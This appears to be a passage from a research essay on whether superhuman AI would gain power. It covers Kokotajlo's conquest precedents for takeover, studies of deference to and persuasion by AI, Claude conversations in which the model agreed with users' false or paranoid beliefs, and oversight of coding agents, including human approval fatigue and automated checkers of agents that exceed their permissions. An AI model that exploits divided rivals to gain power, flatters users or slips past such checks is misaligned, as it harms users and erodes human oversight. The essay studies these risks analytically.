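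The Swedish data fit that expectation. Adams and colleagues checked whether very high intelligence was a handicap for chief executives and found that pay kept rising roughly in a straight line, even when they divided the top scorers into groups of about 1 percent of the population each. There is also little sign of a peak in life generally. Among 48,558 people in American and British studies that began in 1957 or later, higher ability in youth either helped or made nearly no difference to later education, work and health, and was hardly ever harmful at the top. So the peak at 120 may apply to how staff see their middle managers, but it isn't a general law about power.

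### What human differences can't show about machines

Intelligence explains little of who has power now, but we can't conclude from this that superhuman AI would gain little power. A mind with an IQ of 250 would be ten standard deviations above average. If the 0.27 correlation continued in a straight line, this mind would be 2.7 standard deviations above average as a leader, a level reached by about one person in 290. A country with 50 million adults would have more than 170,000 people at least as good. On Simonton's curve, the same mind would be a hopeless leader because nobody would understand it. Neither prediction deserves any trust, because nobody in the data was remotely this intelligent.

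Intelligence could be weakly related to power among humans and still be strongly related to it across a wider range. Weight hardly predicts which of two flyweight boxers will win, because the rules keep them within a few pounds of each other, but it matters a great deal when a flyweight fights a heavyweight. Intelligence might not work like weight, though. Its benefits could level off just above the human range, and we couldn't tell which is true from studies of humans.

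Whether followers can understand their leader may also matter less for AI. Simonton's theory assumes that clever leaders don't simplify what they say, because simplifying would sound condescending to some people and unsophisticated to others. A manager addressing a room has to give everyone the same explanation, but an AI system can talk to each person separately and explain the same plan differently to the accountant and the cleaner. Antonakis and colleagues acknowledge that if everyone could understand and accept what a clever leader said, more intelligence would never reduce the leader's influence, although each increase would add less. People would still have to trust the system, and they might trust it less if nobody could follow its plan without a simplified version.

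The third difficulty is that one person can do only one big job at a time. The Swedish data contain about 150 heads of large companies. Even if boards had chosen only from the cleverest 1 percent of men, nearly 99 percent of that group would have done something else. The link between intelligence and power among people is therefore weak largely because top jobs are scarce and boards look for many other things. But a thousand companies could all install copies of the best AI system, so a small difference in ability could make a far larger difference to who runs the economy.

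The studies still show that being the cleverest person in a society is far from enough to control it, which supports Patel's point about position. But they provide little evidence about how much power a large population of machines would gain if they were all cleverer than any person.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

A few times in history, a small group has gained power over a large society very quickly. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, discussed three of these cases in a 2020 essay, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. He argued that a small force with better technology and more cunning can sometimes conquer a large society, even if its lead is modest and it starts with few resources and little local knowledge.

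Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and two years later he controlled the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532 with 168 men, although Atahualpa had an army of tens of thousands nearby. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque took Goa, Malacca and Hormuz between 1510 and 1515, usually with no more than a couple of thousand men. These ports gave Portugal control over much of the Indian Ocean trade.

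Historians tend to give the conquerors less of the credit. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), Matthew Restall stresses epidemic disease and divisions among the native peoples, as well as steel weapons. In Mexico, for example, the Aztecs drove Cortés out of Tenochtitlan in June 1520 and killed hundreds of his men, but he took the city in August 1521. He was no more intelligent the second time, and he probably had fewer Spanish soldiers. But smallpox had swept through the city and killed the new emperor, Cuitláhuac. Tens of thousands of warriors from Tlaxcala and other enemies of the Aztecs had also joined the siege. Technology played a part too, because Cortés had built a small fleet to control the lake around the city.

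In Peru, Atahualpa had just won a civil war against his brother, and many on the losing side were willing to help the Spanish. The war had probably started because an epidemic killed the previous emperor.

Disease doesn't explain the Portuguese victories, because people around the Indian Ocean had lived with the same diseases as Europeans for centuries. Afonso relied on ships with heavy guns and on local allies such as Timoji, a privateer who encouraged him to attack Goa. But his success was more limited. He held ports rather than inland territory, failed to take Aden in 1513, and never faced the full strength of a large Asian empire. A Chinese fleet defeated Portuguese ships near present-day Hong Kong in 1521.

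Kokotajlo later accepted that disease was important enough to need a caveat, and added that such conquests may be possible only in times of chaos and disruption.

### Intelligence, experience or luck

There is no good evidence that the Spanish were more intelligent than the people they conquered. Pizarro probably couldn't read, but he had access to other people's experience. He knew that Cortés had taken the Aztec emperor hostage, and he did the same to the Inca emperor Atahualpa, who had apparently never heard of the Aztecs' defeat. Spain had ships, letters and returning soldiers to carry news across an ocean, while the Inca had no contact with Mexico. Pizarro's advantage came from his society, much as humanity's advantage over chimpanzees may come from accumulated culture.

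Cortés found allies partly through skill. He learned through interpreters, including an enslaved woman called Malintzin, that many of the Aztecs' subjects and neighbours hated them, and he exploited that hatred. But the leaders of Tlaxcala were also using him to destroy an old enemy. They were intelligent and well informed about local politics, and for a while they got what they wanted. However, they failed to foresee what the Spanish would do afterwards, when many more of them arrived.

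The evidence also includes failed conquests. Hernando de Soto fought under Pizarro in Peru, then led about 600 men into what is now the southeastern United States in 1539. He had similar weapons and more experience than Pizarro had started with. He and about half of his men died there, and the survivors left without conquering anything. The region had many separate chiefdoms, so he could not take control by capturing a single emperor. If ability and technology had been enough, he should have done at least as well as Pizarro.

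The conquests are therefore poor evidence that intelligence brings power, but better evidence that a group can gain power without a huge lead or many resources of its own if it can use those of a divided society. An AI system with little money or hardware might similarly gain both from companies or governments that wanted its help against their rivals, and each of them might think, as the Tlaxcalans did, that it was getting a good bargain. The ignorance may be less one-sided with AI, though, because people can read about both conquests, whereas Atahualpa had no way to read about Cortés.

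### What would settle it

A direct test would be to let AI systems and people compete for power from the same starting position. Suppose investors set up 200 similar companies, each with £1 million, and put AI systems in charge of half. If the AI-run companies steadily took customers from the others, that would suggest that ability can bring economic power without a head start. If they did no better than the others after several generations of more capable systems, the sceptics would have a much stronger case.

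If the AI-run companies and the others started with equal capital, the AI-run companies earned 12 percent a year and the others 8 percent, and all of them reinvested everything, the difference might be hard to see after one year. After twenty years, the AI-run companies would have about two thirds of the total.

Even then, AI-run companies could win for reasons other than intelligence, such as paying no salaries, so it would be better to compare systems of different ability that cost the same to run. The human managers should also have good AI tools, because Grace pointed out that comparing AI with people who don't use it can exaggerate its advantage.

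The most informative version of the experiment would give the less capable systems more money, which could show how much capital would make up for a given gap in ability. The Swedish data allow a similar comparison, showing roughly how many IQ points offset a centimetre of height in someone's chances of becoming a chief executive. If companies run by last year's systems could match those run by this year's with 10 percent more capital, position would still matter a great deal. If they fell behind even with ten times as much, it would be hard to maintain that intelligence is only one advantage among many.

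## Do people defer to machines that judge better than they do?

The doctor in Aghion and Tirole's model follows the machine whenever she has no answer of her own, because that is her best option. Real people may be less sensible, and might abandon a better machine after one bad mistake or follow a machine that is no better than they are. When accuracy doesn't explain the choice, psychologists call rejecting a machine's judgement *algorithm aversion* and preferring it *algorithm appreciation*.

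Researchers have measured deference by asking people how much they trust a machine, by recording how far people change an answer after hearing its advice, and by offering to let it decide for them. These measures can give different results. A man might tell a pollster that he distrusts satnavs, follow his own satnav's route, and still refuse to ride in a self-driving car.

### Giving up on a better forecaster

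*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), the paper that made algorithm aversion famous, reported five studies with 2,367 participants. In the first, 361 people played the part of business school admissions officers and predicted how past students had ranked among their classmates, using information such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made predictions from the same information.

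Some participants first saw how 15 of the model's predictions had turned out. Others saw the results of their own predictions, of both, or of neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine their pay for ten more students. Each prediction within five percentiles of the truth earned a dollar.

People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it make better predictions than they did. They also had less confidence in it, rating it about 2.5 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.0 among people who had seen no results. Seeing their own mistakes did not clearly change their confidence in themselves. Choosing their own predictions over the model's cost participants money, because the model's were worth $1.78 on average and their own were worth $1.38.

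It was reasonable for the participants to lose confidence in the model, though. It missed by about 22 percentiles on average, and guessing the 50th percentile every time would have missed by only 25 if the students' ranks were evenly spread. But the participants' own estimates missed by almost 27, slightly worse than that constant guess, so it was unreasonable for them to keep so much confidence in themselves.

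Other studies in the series used an easier task, ranking American states by their number of airline passengers. The model made about half as much error as people did, and seeing its results still made people less likely to choose it, though the effect seems to have been weaker. The reported statistics imply a correlation of 0.38 between seeing both sets of results and rejecting the model in the admissions task, but only 0.12 and 0.15 in the two airline studies. The tasks differed in other ways too, so the model's quality may not fully explain the weaker effect. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that people would choose a model if its advantage were large enough. A superhuman AI might have that advantage, at least on questions where people could see how often it was right.

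### Preferring a machine before it makes mistakes

A few years later, *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reported what looked like the opposite result. 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice, and guessed again. Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound too low. Half read that it came from other people and half that it came from an algorithm. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged other people's guesses.

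The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice. Changing a first guess of 143 to the advised 163 counted as giving the advice a weight of 100 percent, and staying at 143 counted as giving it no weight. On average, people gave the advice a weight of 45 percent if they thought it came from an algorithm and 30 percent if they thought it came from people. Someone who started at 143 would typically finish at 152 in the first case and 149 in the second.

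The same thing happened when people predicted the popularity of songs, and even when they predicted whether one stranger would find another attractive. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment. On average, the researchers expected people to prefer human advice, so belief in algorithm aversion was apparently more widespread among experts than the evidence justified.

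These findings are compatible with the earlier ones. Participants in *Algorithm appreciation* had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, and people in Dietvorst's studies who hadn't seen any mistakes either preferred the model or were roughly indifferent. People seem to start with a fairly good opinion of algorithms and lower it sharply after seeing one make mistakes.

Whether people defer to an algorithm also depends on whose judgment they would use instead. When Logg and colleagues repeated part of the airline study, 88 percent of people chose the algorithm's estimate over another person's, but only 66 percent chose it over their own. Some apparent distrust of machines is therefore overconfidence in one's own judgment.

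People can prefer a machine's advice to a person's and still give it too little weight. In a further experiment, one group got advice from a randomly chosen person, and the other got advice from an algorithm that drew on 314 people. To be as accurate as possible, they should have given the person's guess a weight of about 50 percent and the algorithm's a weight of about 100 percent. They actually gave the person's guess 24 percent and the algorithm's 34 percent, so the group advised by the algorithm fell further short of the ideal weight.

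### Experts and the right to adjust

For AI systems to gain authority over important decisions, the people who now make those decisions will often have to accept it, and they may be harder to persuade than the general public. Logg and colleagues gave 70 national security professionals and 301 members of the public the same forecasting questions, such as whether Britain would formally begin to leave the European Union by July 2017. The professionals made little use of advice from any source. When the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's. This accuracy result is weaker evidence than the finding that the professionals made little use of advice, because it rests on only three forecasts and the advice on one of them was badly wrong.

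Doctors and officials who react the same way could delay the transfer of authority for years. But they can't stop everybody else from using the machine. A patient who asks a chatbot about her symptoms and decides not to see a doctor has given the machine some influence without needing doctors' approval.

People are also much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly, as Dietvorst and his co-authors found in a follow-up called *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*. The size of the permitted change made little difference. This should worry anyone who relies on human oversight, because a small and mostly useless right to interfere may be enough to make people comfortable with a machine that makes nearly all the decisions. The hospital's doctor could still overrule the bed rankings but hardly ever did, and she might have objected much sooner if the board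 had taken that power away in the first week.

### When people prefer machines

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a review in *Psychological Bulletin*, combined more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants, according to MIT Sloan. Its explanation is that people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than a human and don't think the task requires attention to what makes an individual different. Otherwise, they tend to prefer a human. For example, people tend to prefer AI for predicting a product's sales or estimating when an artist made a painting.

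As AI improves, people could come to believe that it is more capable than humans at almost every task. The worry that it overlooks what is different about each person might last much longer. A woman choosing a cancer treatment may believe that a machine is more accurate on average, but worry that it will treat her as an average patient. She could be mistaken, since a machine with her full medical history might know far more about her particular case than a doctor with ten minutes to spare. If so, people's resistance could fade once they had used such a system for a while.

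Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) reviewed two decades of research on how consumers respond to AI and found mild aversion overall. Across 440 results from 76,142 people, the average difference was about a fifth of a standard deviation. This means that if one randomly chosen person responded to an AI and another to a human, the person responding to the AI would be less favourable about 56 percent of the time. Zehnle and colleagues say this aversion is changing quickly and often results from how researchers study it. For example, people respond differently depending on what researchers call the AI. The average also includes many systems that were much worse than today's, so it is a poor guide to how people will treat better ones.

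High stakes and moral questions make people more reluctant to defer to machines. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) reviews earlier research in which people disliked using algorithms for subjective or emotional tasks, and objected more strongly on ethical grounds when the advice affected high-risk decisions. People also found algorithms hard to understand, which put them off even when the algorithms produced better results. This suggests that AI will most easily gain authority over routine and measurable decisions. For example, a government might let AI detect tax fraud long before letting it decide whom to imprison.

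### Trust and advice can come apart

Moral questions are a useful test of deference because people can rarely check the answer. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) gave participants advice about everyday moral dilemmas. Participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy than language models, but the models' advice changed their judgements just as much.

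People may have been persuaded by the models' arguments rather than deferring to the models. To test this, Landes and colleagues had a language model defend its recommendation with good reasons, no reasons or absurd ones. Good reasons were no more persuasive than no reasons, though absurd ones may have made the advice less persuasive. People seem to have accepted the recommendation unless something about it looked obviously wrong. They also judged each answer separately, rather than by how well the model had done before. In the business-school experiment, by contrast, seeing the record once changed people's minds. This may be because people can measure how wrong a forecast was, but usually can't do the same for moral advice.

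The gap between trust and behaviour seems to exist in many countries. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) describes a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries, who generally trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones but still tended to move their judgements towards the AI's advice.

People can also trust an AI adviser without its advice changing what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), some people discussed a donation with an AI or another human before deciding how to spend real money, while others got no advice. People rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also as more sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter or agree. Donations did not differ between the groups.

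People sometimes take advice from a machine they trust less, or ignore one they trust more, so we can't predict from surveys of trust alone who will control decisions.

People also may not prefer the most capable machine. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts compared advice on well-being from language models with the most popular replies on Reddit, and ranked the models higher for effectiveness and warmth. They also preferred GPT-4o to the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy, although GPT-5 did better on standard tests of ability. If ordinary users have similar tastes, a system could take influence from one with better judgment by being more pleasant.

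### Changing minds without better judgement

An AI system might also get its way by arguing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from June, reports four experiments with 6,923 listeners and nearly 19,000 text conversations. Listeners rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked to a human or an AI who tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them which they were talking to. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

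The human persuaders included the top performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants, professional fundraisers, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters had voted on which policies everyone would argue for and had spent about eight paid hours preparing. The best performers could win up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Average shift in agreement, in points |
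|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 |
| Top tournament performers | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

Hackenburg and colleagues assessed 275 people individually on these policies, and none did better than the AI's average. Of the listeners who initially opposed the proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to humans, depending on the group of humans.

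The AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. A debater took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote almost 300 words in less than a second. When limited to human speed and length, the AI did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also reduced its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and listeners could hardly tell when their partner was making things up.

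This is evidence that AI can influence people, but not that people defer to better judges. The listeners didn't know they were talking to an AI, so they could not have been deferring to its reputation. And if false claims persuade people as well as true ones, an AI that makes many claims but has poor judgement could be as persuasive as a wise one. In a public debate, access to the most persuasive AI might matter more than being right.

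In the last experiment, listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with the unrelated chat, and the professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. Maier and colleagues found that their AI had no effect on donations, perhaps because its role was to advise, while this one had instructions to raise money. As Narayanan and Kapoor warned, we can learn little from donations like these about whether AI can persuade people to act against their own interests.

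The effects also faded. In September 2026 the researchers contacted the listeners again, and 2,782 of those who had discussed policies answered, typically ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the fundraisers had any detectable effect on a new donation. So one 14-minute conversation gives an AI very little lasting influence. But people can talk to a chatbot every day, and nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

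### What users ask Claude to decide

Laboratory studies can't show how often people hand over decisions when nobody has set them a task. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude models between 12 and 19 December 2025. They used AI models to read and classify the conversations to protect users' privacy. Several of the researchers, including Sharma, worked at Anthropic.

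Researchers examined conversations with Claude for *disempowerment potential*, the risk that a conversation would leave someone with false beliefs, with moral judgements that weren't really their own, or acting against their own values. Some people repeatedly asked Claude what to write to someone they were attracted to, then apparently sent its words unchanged. Claude also agreed with users who believed that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them.

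Severe cases were rare. The most common type, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But at that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1 percent of those about software.

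The rates are hard to measure precisely. Sharma and colleagues checked the AI's ratings against human ones and found that more than 95 percent were within one level on a four-level scale. This suggests large errors are rare, but a conversation that the AI rated severe and a person rated moderate would still count as a match. Even infrequent errors matter because severe cases are so rare. If the AI wrongly labelled one conversation in 2,000 as carrying a severe risk of false beliefs, those errors would account for about two thirds of the cases it found.

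The figures measure the potential for harm rather than actual harm, because a transcript rarely shows what a user believes, values or does afterwards. If someone asks Claude to write a difficult message to her sister, the conversation could look the same whether she later regrets sending it or finds that it expresses exactly what she wanted to say. Sharma and colleagues compare this with medicine, where doctors have a lot of control over what patients know and which drugs they can get, but only some would misuse it.

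They also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user returning to say that a message Claude had drafted didn't sound like them. They found actions of this kind in 0.018 percent of conversations, and people acting on false beliefs in 0.048 percent. The true figures are probably higher, since many people who regret taking advice never go back to say so.

In a different set of conversations, those on which users had chosen to give feedback, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. The rise coincided with the release of new Claude models, which may have behaved differently. But the kind of person who gives feedback may have changed, or users may have come to trust AI more and ask it more personal questions. Sharma and colleagues don't claim to know which explanation is right. Researchers could test them by giving the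 same conversations to the old and new models, and by comparing users who gave feedback throughout the year with those who had only just started.

Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, but that doesn't show that they wanted to give up control. When a conversation risked creating false beliefs, the most common cause was that Claude had agreed too readily with what the user already thought, so the machine was deferring to the person. The requests for romantic messages are better evidence that people hand over decisions, and they show that people may do so without proof that the machine judges better. A company that trained its models to earn approval could encourage models to agree too readily and people to hand over decisions.

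### What people say about AI in charge

Surveys measure attitudes to authority more directly, but the answers depend heavily on the question. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, regularly asks around a thousand people in dozens of countries about AI. In 2025 its respondents expressed more trust in AI chatbots than in their elected representatives. This may reflect low trust in politicians more than high trust in chatbots. People can also trust a chatbot more than a politician without wanting it to make political decisions.

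The Pew Research Center has come closer to asking what AI should be allowed to do. In June 2025 it asked 5,023 American adults whether AI should play a big role, a small role or no role in various activities. About three quarters would accept at least a small role in weather forecasting, but around six in ten wanted AI to have no role in deciding how to govern the country. Those who accepted a role in government may have been thinking of an adviser, or of a tool that summarises letters from the public, so the survey doesn't show how many people would let AI make a decision that no official could overrule.

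The Sentience Institute, an American research organisation, surveyed 3,500 American adults across 2021 and 2023. In 2023, 38 percent supported legal rights for sentient AI, meaning AI that can have feelings. Respondents had to suppose that the AI was sentient, so those 38 percent would not necessarily give rights to a chatbot, although one in five respondents believed that some AI systems were already sentient. In the same year, 63 percent supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. People had much less experience of capable AI then than they do now.

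Few people seem to hold all the beliefs that would lead them from accepting that an AI is more intelligent than humans to granting it authority and rights. They can trust a chatbot more than a politician and still want it kept out of government, much as Estlund distinguishes knowing best from having authority. They can also support rights for machines that feel while opposing the creation of machines more intelligent than humans. But these opinions may not predict how people would act, since in the moral-advice experiments people who said they trusted the machine less still followed its advice.

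### An experiment that would link them

Researchers could track whether the same people come to trust an AI, take its advice and then give it authority. They could hire 600 people for three months to decide old benefit claims whose correct outcomes were already known. Each person would have an AI adviser and earn £1 for every correct decision. The researchers would vary the adviser's accuracy and whether people saw its mistakes.

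Every week, the researchers would ask people how much they trusted the adviser and record how often its advice changed their decisions. They would then offer to let the adviser decide the next week's claims alone. Some people could cancel at any time, and others would have to accept the arrangement for a month. Programmers already make a similar choice when they decide whether a coding agent needs their approval for each step, but they rarely know how often the agent was right.

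The experiment could also measure how much people would pay to keep the final say. Suppose each correct yes-or-no decision earns £1, the adviser gets 90 out of 100 right, and someone overrules it ten times. If the adviser was right in seven of those ten cases, she loses £7 and gains £3, so overruling it costs her £4. If she would pay another £5 to keep the right to overrule it, even after seeing these results, she must value making the decisions for some reason other than accuracy. If most people gave up that right to save a few pounds, Pew's finding that they want AI kept out of government would look less reliable.

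In the last month, the researchers could secretly make the adviser worse. People who were still checking some of its claims would have a chance to notice and take back control. The others might keep trusting it, because they would have stopped collecting evidence that could change their minds. The researchers could then see how much damage the adviser did before people took back control, and whether those who had delegated longest were slowest to do so.

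## How much authority have people given machines in practice?

Machines are better than people at chess, at reading some medical scans and probably at driving in some cities, but people have given them very different amounts of authority in each. Meanwhile, Albania has given the title of minister to a program with no record of making judgments. We can compare such cases by asking whether the machine was better than people, what people let it decide, how quickly they did so, who stayed liable for its mistakes, and whether anyone could take the decision back.

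### Programmers and their agents

A coding agent is an AI system that writes software by reading and editing files and running commands on a programmer's computer. One wrong command can delete a database, so when Anthropic released its agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, the default setting made it ask for approval as it worked, though users could turn this off.

Programmers gave agents more freedom before it was clear that the agents made them more productive. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes one study in which the AI tools of early 2025 slowed down experienced developers, who thought they were working faster. In another, developers at Microsoft completed more work after they adopted coding agents.

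Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports how much freedom users gave Claude Code. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving any of its actions in about 20 percent of sessions. People who had used it for about 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. Some of this difference may exist because people who never trusted the agent probably stopped using it long before their 750th session.

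Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. (A turn is the work Claude does between receiving an instruction and stopping.) Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users watch the agent and step in when they need to. That is plausible, but new users who are asked to approve each step can stop the agent by refusing, which doesn't count as an interruption. Some interruptions also had little to do with supervision, such as the 7 percent in which the user had enough help to carry on alone.

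The longest periods of independent work by AI agents grew between October 2025 and January 2026. The length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, though the typical turn still lasted about 45 seconds. The increase was smooth across several model releases. If people gave agents more freedom as soon as the agents could handle it, the length should have jumped whenever a better model came out. Anthropic concludes that its models could handle more independence than people were giving them. Habit and trust may therefore affect the pace of delegation as much as ability does.

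### What to build and how to build it

Claude Code users have given Claude authority over most of the details of how software is written, but have kept most of the authority over what to build. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used AI to classify the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. People made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only about 20 percent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

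Experts delegated more to Claude than novices did. One instruction from an expert set off about 12 actions, compared with about five for a novice. An expert can describe exactly what she wants and tell whether she got it, so she has less need to check each step. Expertise also seems to improve results, since people with at least intermediate knowledge achieved a verified success in about 30 percent of sessions, compared with 15 percent for novices. However, Claude judged both expertise and success from transcripts, and Anthropic could not see whether anyone went on to use the software.

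### Replacing the human check

In August 2026, about eighteen months after releasing Claude Code, Anthropic stopped making users' step-by-step approval of its actions the default for most individual and team subscribers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the replacement, in which a separate AI checker examines each action, allows safe ones, and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems.

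Anthropic's main argument was that people had largely stopped checking. Users approved 97 percent of requests, though this is weak evidence by itself, because a perfectly careful person would approve 99.9 percent if only one command in a thousand were dangerous. But a quarter of interactive sessions also began with permission checks switched off, so without an automated check, many users would have had no check at all.

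An experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides better evidence. Partway through each tester's session, a single request changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic's figures imply these results:

| | Checker blocked it | Checker allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands and the checker caught 89 percent. Together they would have caught 943, compared with 937 for the checker alone, a gain of only about half a percentage point. The testers also got worse as a session went on, blocking about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

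The testers were not working on their own projects, and programmers might read more carefully when their customers' data is at risk. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the checker. But users chose their own settings, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

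Anthropic ran or commissioned the tests itself, and it has a commercial interest in the results because an agent that doesn't stop to ask questions can do more paid work. But Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by another researcher, Yan, with a similar result. Yan asked 113 people to supervise a simulated day of an agent's actions, and they explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond what the agent should have done. Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, warn that people may keep approving actions because they are tired rather than because they agree.

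People may still be able to supervise an agent by reviewing its plans. Users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3 percent of its individual requests. People seem to be much better at judging whether a plan is what they want than at spotting one bad command among hundreds of good ones. If they continue to review plans, the new default mostly removes a check they were doing badly.

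The checker could still lead to more harm if people respond by using agents much more. In the experiment, the testers let through 910 dangerous commands and the checker let through 116, about an eighth as many. If a company switched to the checker and then let its agents run eight times as many commands, about as many dangerous ones would get through as before.

This delegation is easy to revoke. A user can return to manual approval with a keystroke, and a company's administrators can turn the checker off for everyone. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. If the agent deletes a customer's data, the customer will still hold the company that was using it responsible, not the agent. But Anthropic switched individual and team subscribers over automatically unless they or their administrators had already chosen a setting, and many may never switch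 back. In late October it was about to introduce the same default in most of its other apps.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) compared five commercial AI agents in May and June and found that frequent requests for approval could make users appear to be in control while their actual control shrank. With one ChatGPT feature, for example, users could not set any rules for what the agent did in a remote browser.

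Organisations can instead require human approval only for the decisions where it matters most. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing service in which an agent can freely edit files in the user's project. The agent must ask the user before submitting a computing job, even if the user has turned off approval for routine commands. It must also ask before changing files elsewhere in the user's home directory, because some of those changes could alter the agent's permissions.

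### A quarter of Anthropic's research

Anthropic said in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. If the figures are right, this is the fastest transfer of responsibility in any of these cases.

Claude does this work under human supervision, so the 26 percent does not mean that it has the final say over a quarter of the research, sets the company's priorities or decides which models to release. Similarly, a junior scientist can lead a project while her professor decides whether to fund it. The figure also doesn't show how important the work was, and Anthropic acknowledges using its own models to make the ratings. Outside researchers could check them by rating a random sample of projects without seeing Claude's ratings.

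### Cars

Google began its self-driving project in 2009, and its successor, Waymo, first offered driverless taxi rides to the public in 2020. Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, compared 56.7 million miles of its driverless travel with human driving in the same cities. They calculated that Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer crashes in which someone was seriously injured or killed.

This is strong evidence that the cars prevent injuries, but we can't tell from it how well they prevent deaths. About 1.2 people die in crashes for every 100 million miles that Americans drive. If Waymo's cars were as dangerous as the average driver, there would still be about an even chance of no deaths in 56.7 million miles. A car that is safer on average can also be worse at something specific. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses.

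In California, a company needs permits from two state agencies before it can charge for driverless rides. The permits can limit where and when the cars operate, and the passenger chooses the destination.

Regulators have also taken this authority away. In October 2023, a car operated by Waymo's rival Cruise dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another vehicle knocked her into its path. About three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxis the following year.

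Lawmakers have had to decide who is responsible when a self-driving car does something wrong. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company responsible for how an authorised self-driving car behaves. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn but couldn't issue a ticket because there was no driver. A state law that took effect in July 2026 lets police send a notice to the manufacturer instead.

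### Medical scans

Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would obviously be better than them within five years. AI has become very good at some of their work, but radiologists still have authority over most of it.

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each breast scan. The MASAI trial divided nearly 106,000 women between this method and one in which AI first rated the risk of cancer. In the AI group, two radiologists read only the scans with the highest ratings, and one radiologist read each of the rest. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported that the AI method found 29 percent more cancers, with about 61,000 human readings instead of 110,000.

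The AI replaced almost half of the human judgements without officially diagnosing anyone. A radiologist still read every scan and stayed responsible for the result, but the AI's rating determined whether a second doctor would look and could influence what the first one saw. A hospital could reverse this by going back to two readers for every scan, if it still had enough radiologists.

By 2025, American regulators had authorised more than a thousand medical devices that use AI, most of them for radiology. Nearly all help a doctor make a decision. One exception, originally called IDx-DR, examines photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes. In 2018, regulators allowed it to decide whether a patient needed to see a specialist, with no doctor interpreting the images. In its main trial, it correctly identified about 87 percent of the patients with the condition and 91 percent of those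 without it. The company that makes it has accepted liability for its mistakes.

These results were good but not superhuman. The system was useful because many people with diabetes never have their eyes examined, and an ordinary clinic could use it without an eye specialist. It gained authority partly because often no doctor was available to make the decision. Similarly, people may let AI give legal advice to tenants who can't afford a lawyer long before they let it replace judges.

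### Chess

Chess programs have been better than the best humans for about two decades. Magnus Carlsen's highest rating was 2882, while the strongest programs are rated above 3600 on lists that compare programs with one another. Those lists use a different scale from the human one, but if the gap were really 700 points, Carlsen could expect to score fewer than two points in 100 games.

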